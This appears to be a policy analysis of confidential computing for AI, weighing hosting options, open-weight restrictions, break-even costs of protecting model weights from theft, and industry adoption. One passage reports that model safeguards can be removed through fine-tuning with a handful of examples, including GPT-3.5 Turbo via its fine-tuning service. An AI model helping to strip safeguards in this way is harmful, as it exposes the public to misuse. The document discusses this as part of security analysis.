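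A trusted domestic host protects against orders from foreign governments. It suits a hospital whose country has a good national computing centre, but many countries have few domestic options. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have regions with GPUs. The United States and China together have 49 of the 101 GPU-equipped regions.

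Owning the machines removes the need for a host. For a leading developer, this means building data centres, which takes so long that developers rent instead. A hospital may need to buy only a single server, but it would have to maintain and guard it itself. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) describes desktop machines on which companies can fine-tune open models with their own data, and which can now work in groups of up to eight. NVIDIA profits from selling these machines. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Tom's Hardware) reports that rents for AI chips are falling in some regions, which weakens the financial case for buying.

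### Whether restricting weights makes AI safer

Local training depends on developers continuing to publish good models. Gomes argues that governments should not restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, because people would move to options with less oversight: using banned tools in secret, depending more on foreign clouds or turning to suppliers outside Western rules. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

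The main reply, which appears in Gomes's own paper, is that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards within minutes using a few dozen training examples, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Gomes answers that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

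That answer is only partly convincing. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the examples, close the account and withdraw the altered model, but nobody can recall published weights. Gomes proposes that chips record large training runs and report regularly to an authority, but accepts that older chips without these features would stay in use for years. The evidence on displacement is indirect, because it concerns smuggled chips and office chatbots, not withheld weights. Even if Gomes is right about publication, a developer that chooses not to publish a model still has good reason to stop a host from copying it.

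### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer spends *R* on a training run, and confidential mode adds a share *c* to that cost. Let *q* be the chance that someone steals the model through the host, *s* the share of such thefts that the protection prevents, and *L* the developer's loss from a theft. The protection pays for itself if

*q* · *s* · *L* > *c* · *R*.

Every input below is an assumption. The run costs $100 million, the overhead is 9%, and the protection prevents 80% of thefts through the host. Confidential mode therefore adds $9 million. The table shows the expected saving minus that cost.

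| Assumed chance of theft through the host | Assumed loss of $100 million | Assumed loss of $1 billion | Assumed loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$8.9 million | −$8.2 million | −$1 million |
| 1% | −$8.2 million | −$1 million | +$71 million |
| 5% | −$5 million | +$31 million | +$391 million |

If the loss from theft would be $1 billion, the developer breaks even when the chance of theft is $9 million / (0.8 × $1 billion), or about 1.1%. If the loss would be $100 million, the break-even chance is about 11%. The developer keeps its own copy of a stolen model but loses sales and its lead over competitors, so the loss can be much smaller or larger than the cost of training.

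Nobody has good evidence for *q*, because there was no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

The 9% is also optimistic for pretraining, because it comes from a fine-tuning job on one server. At an assumed 25%, the break-even chance for a $1 billion loss rises to 3.1%. Delay adds to the cost. A 90-day run that takes 9% longer finishes eight days late, which nearly doubles the total cost if each day of delay loses an assumed $1 million in revenue. The overhead also grows with the cost of the run. VentureBeat cites research by Epoch AI showing that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million run becomes a $1 billion run in under three years, and a 9% overhead on it costs $90 million.

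A developer should also compare confidential mode with other safeguards. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% and the loss would be $1 billion. If the developer could halve that chance by posting its own guards for $3 million, the guards would save an expected $5 million. Adding confidential mode would then save only another $4 million in expected losses, at a cost of $9 million.

The calculation changes if it includes harm to other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and the public $5 billion, again with a 1% chance. Confidential mode would reduce the developer's expected loss by $4 million, which is not enough to justify paying for it, but it would reduce the combined expected loss by $44 million. A regulator could therefore have good reason to require protection that a developer would reasonably decline to buy.

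The slowdown hardly matters for a hospital, because the 11 minutes that confidential mode added to a two-hour job cost about $4.40 on eight GPUs at the assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour. Staff time costs far more. If setting up the system takes $15,000 of an engineer's time and a breach would cost $2 million, both assumed, the protection pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a breach by about 0.75 percentage points.

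### Who has adopted it

The large deployments of confidential hardware all run models that are already trained. Meta uses it for WhatsApp's AI features and Google for Private AI Compute. In June 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple's adoption is the strongest sign of confidence of the three, because Apple is sending its users' requests to another company's machines.

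The clearest commercial example of confidential training is Workshop Labs, whose customers send sensitive data to fine-tune open models on Tinfoil's protected servers. No leading developer appears to have announced a confidential pretraining run.

CoreWeave says it "intends" to protect data in use on eight-GPU Rubin servers, starting with selected dedicated machines. It also encrypts network traffic with a standard called MACsec, which keeps out wiretappers. But MACsec encrypts each link separately, so the equipment between links, and therefore the host, can read the data. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists SpaceX's AI division among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's technology, but this does not mean that Anthropic's jobs on SpaceX's machines use it.

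The main reason for the gap is probably that the companies with the largest training runs often own the data centres or have a strong contract with the host, while their users always send requests to somebody else's computer. Users' chats can also become evidence in lawsuits. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, perfectforward notes that a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats in its dispute with the *New York Times*. A company that cannot read its users' chats has less to hand over, and it can advertise that privacy.

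Serving a model is also technically easier than training one, because it does not need protected links among thousands of GPUs. Rubin supports protected regions that span several machines, and Tinfoil expects this to matter particularly for training.

Serving also has a defence against physical attack that training lacks. Apple's system prevents an attacker from steering a chosen user's requests to a particular machine, so someone who has tampered with one server sees only the requests that happen to arrive there. A training job stays on known machines for weeks, and a thief needs only to copy the weights from the right ones.

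### The best option in each case

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model should do so on its own server if it has the staff to run one, or at a national computing centre it trusts. If it has neither, a confidential server in a commercial cloud is good value, because the job fits on one machine and the slowdown costs a few dollars.

A customer that fine-tunes a proprietary model will usually have to rely on a contract with audits, since few providers can yet keep both the data and the weights confidential. If the data is too sensitive for that, the customer should fine-tune an open model on protected or local machines, even if the result is somewhat less capable.

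A developer should pretrain in its own data centres, or at a host that doesn't compete with it, rather than on a rival's cluster, and use the rival's machines to serve models in confidential mode. If it has no other capacity for pretraining, it should lease a whole building from the rival, post its own guards and train in confidential mode, after measuring the slowdown on a short trial run.

A state that trains a model under an AI agreement should use a domestic data centre it already trusts. It has little need to hide the run from that host, so its money is better spent on the commitments, network taps and inspections that would convince the other states.
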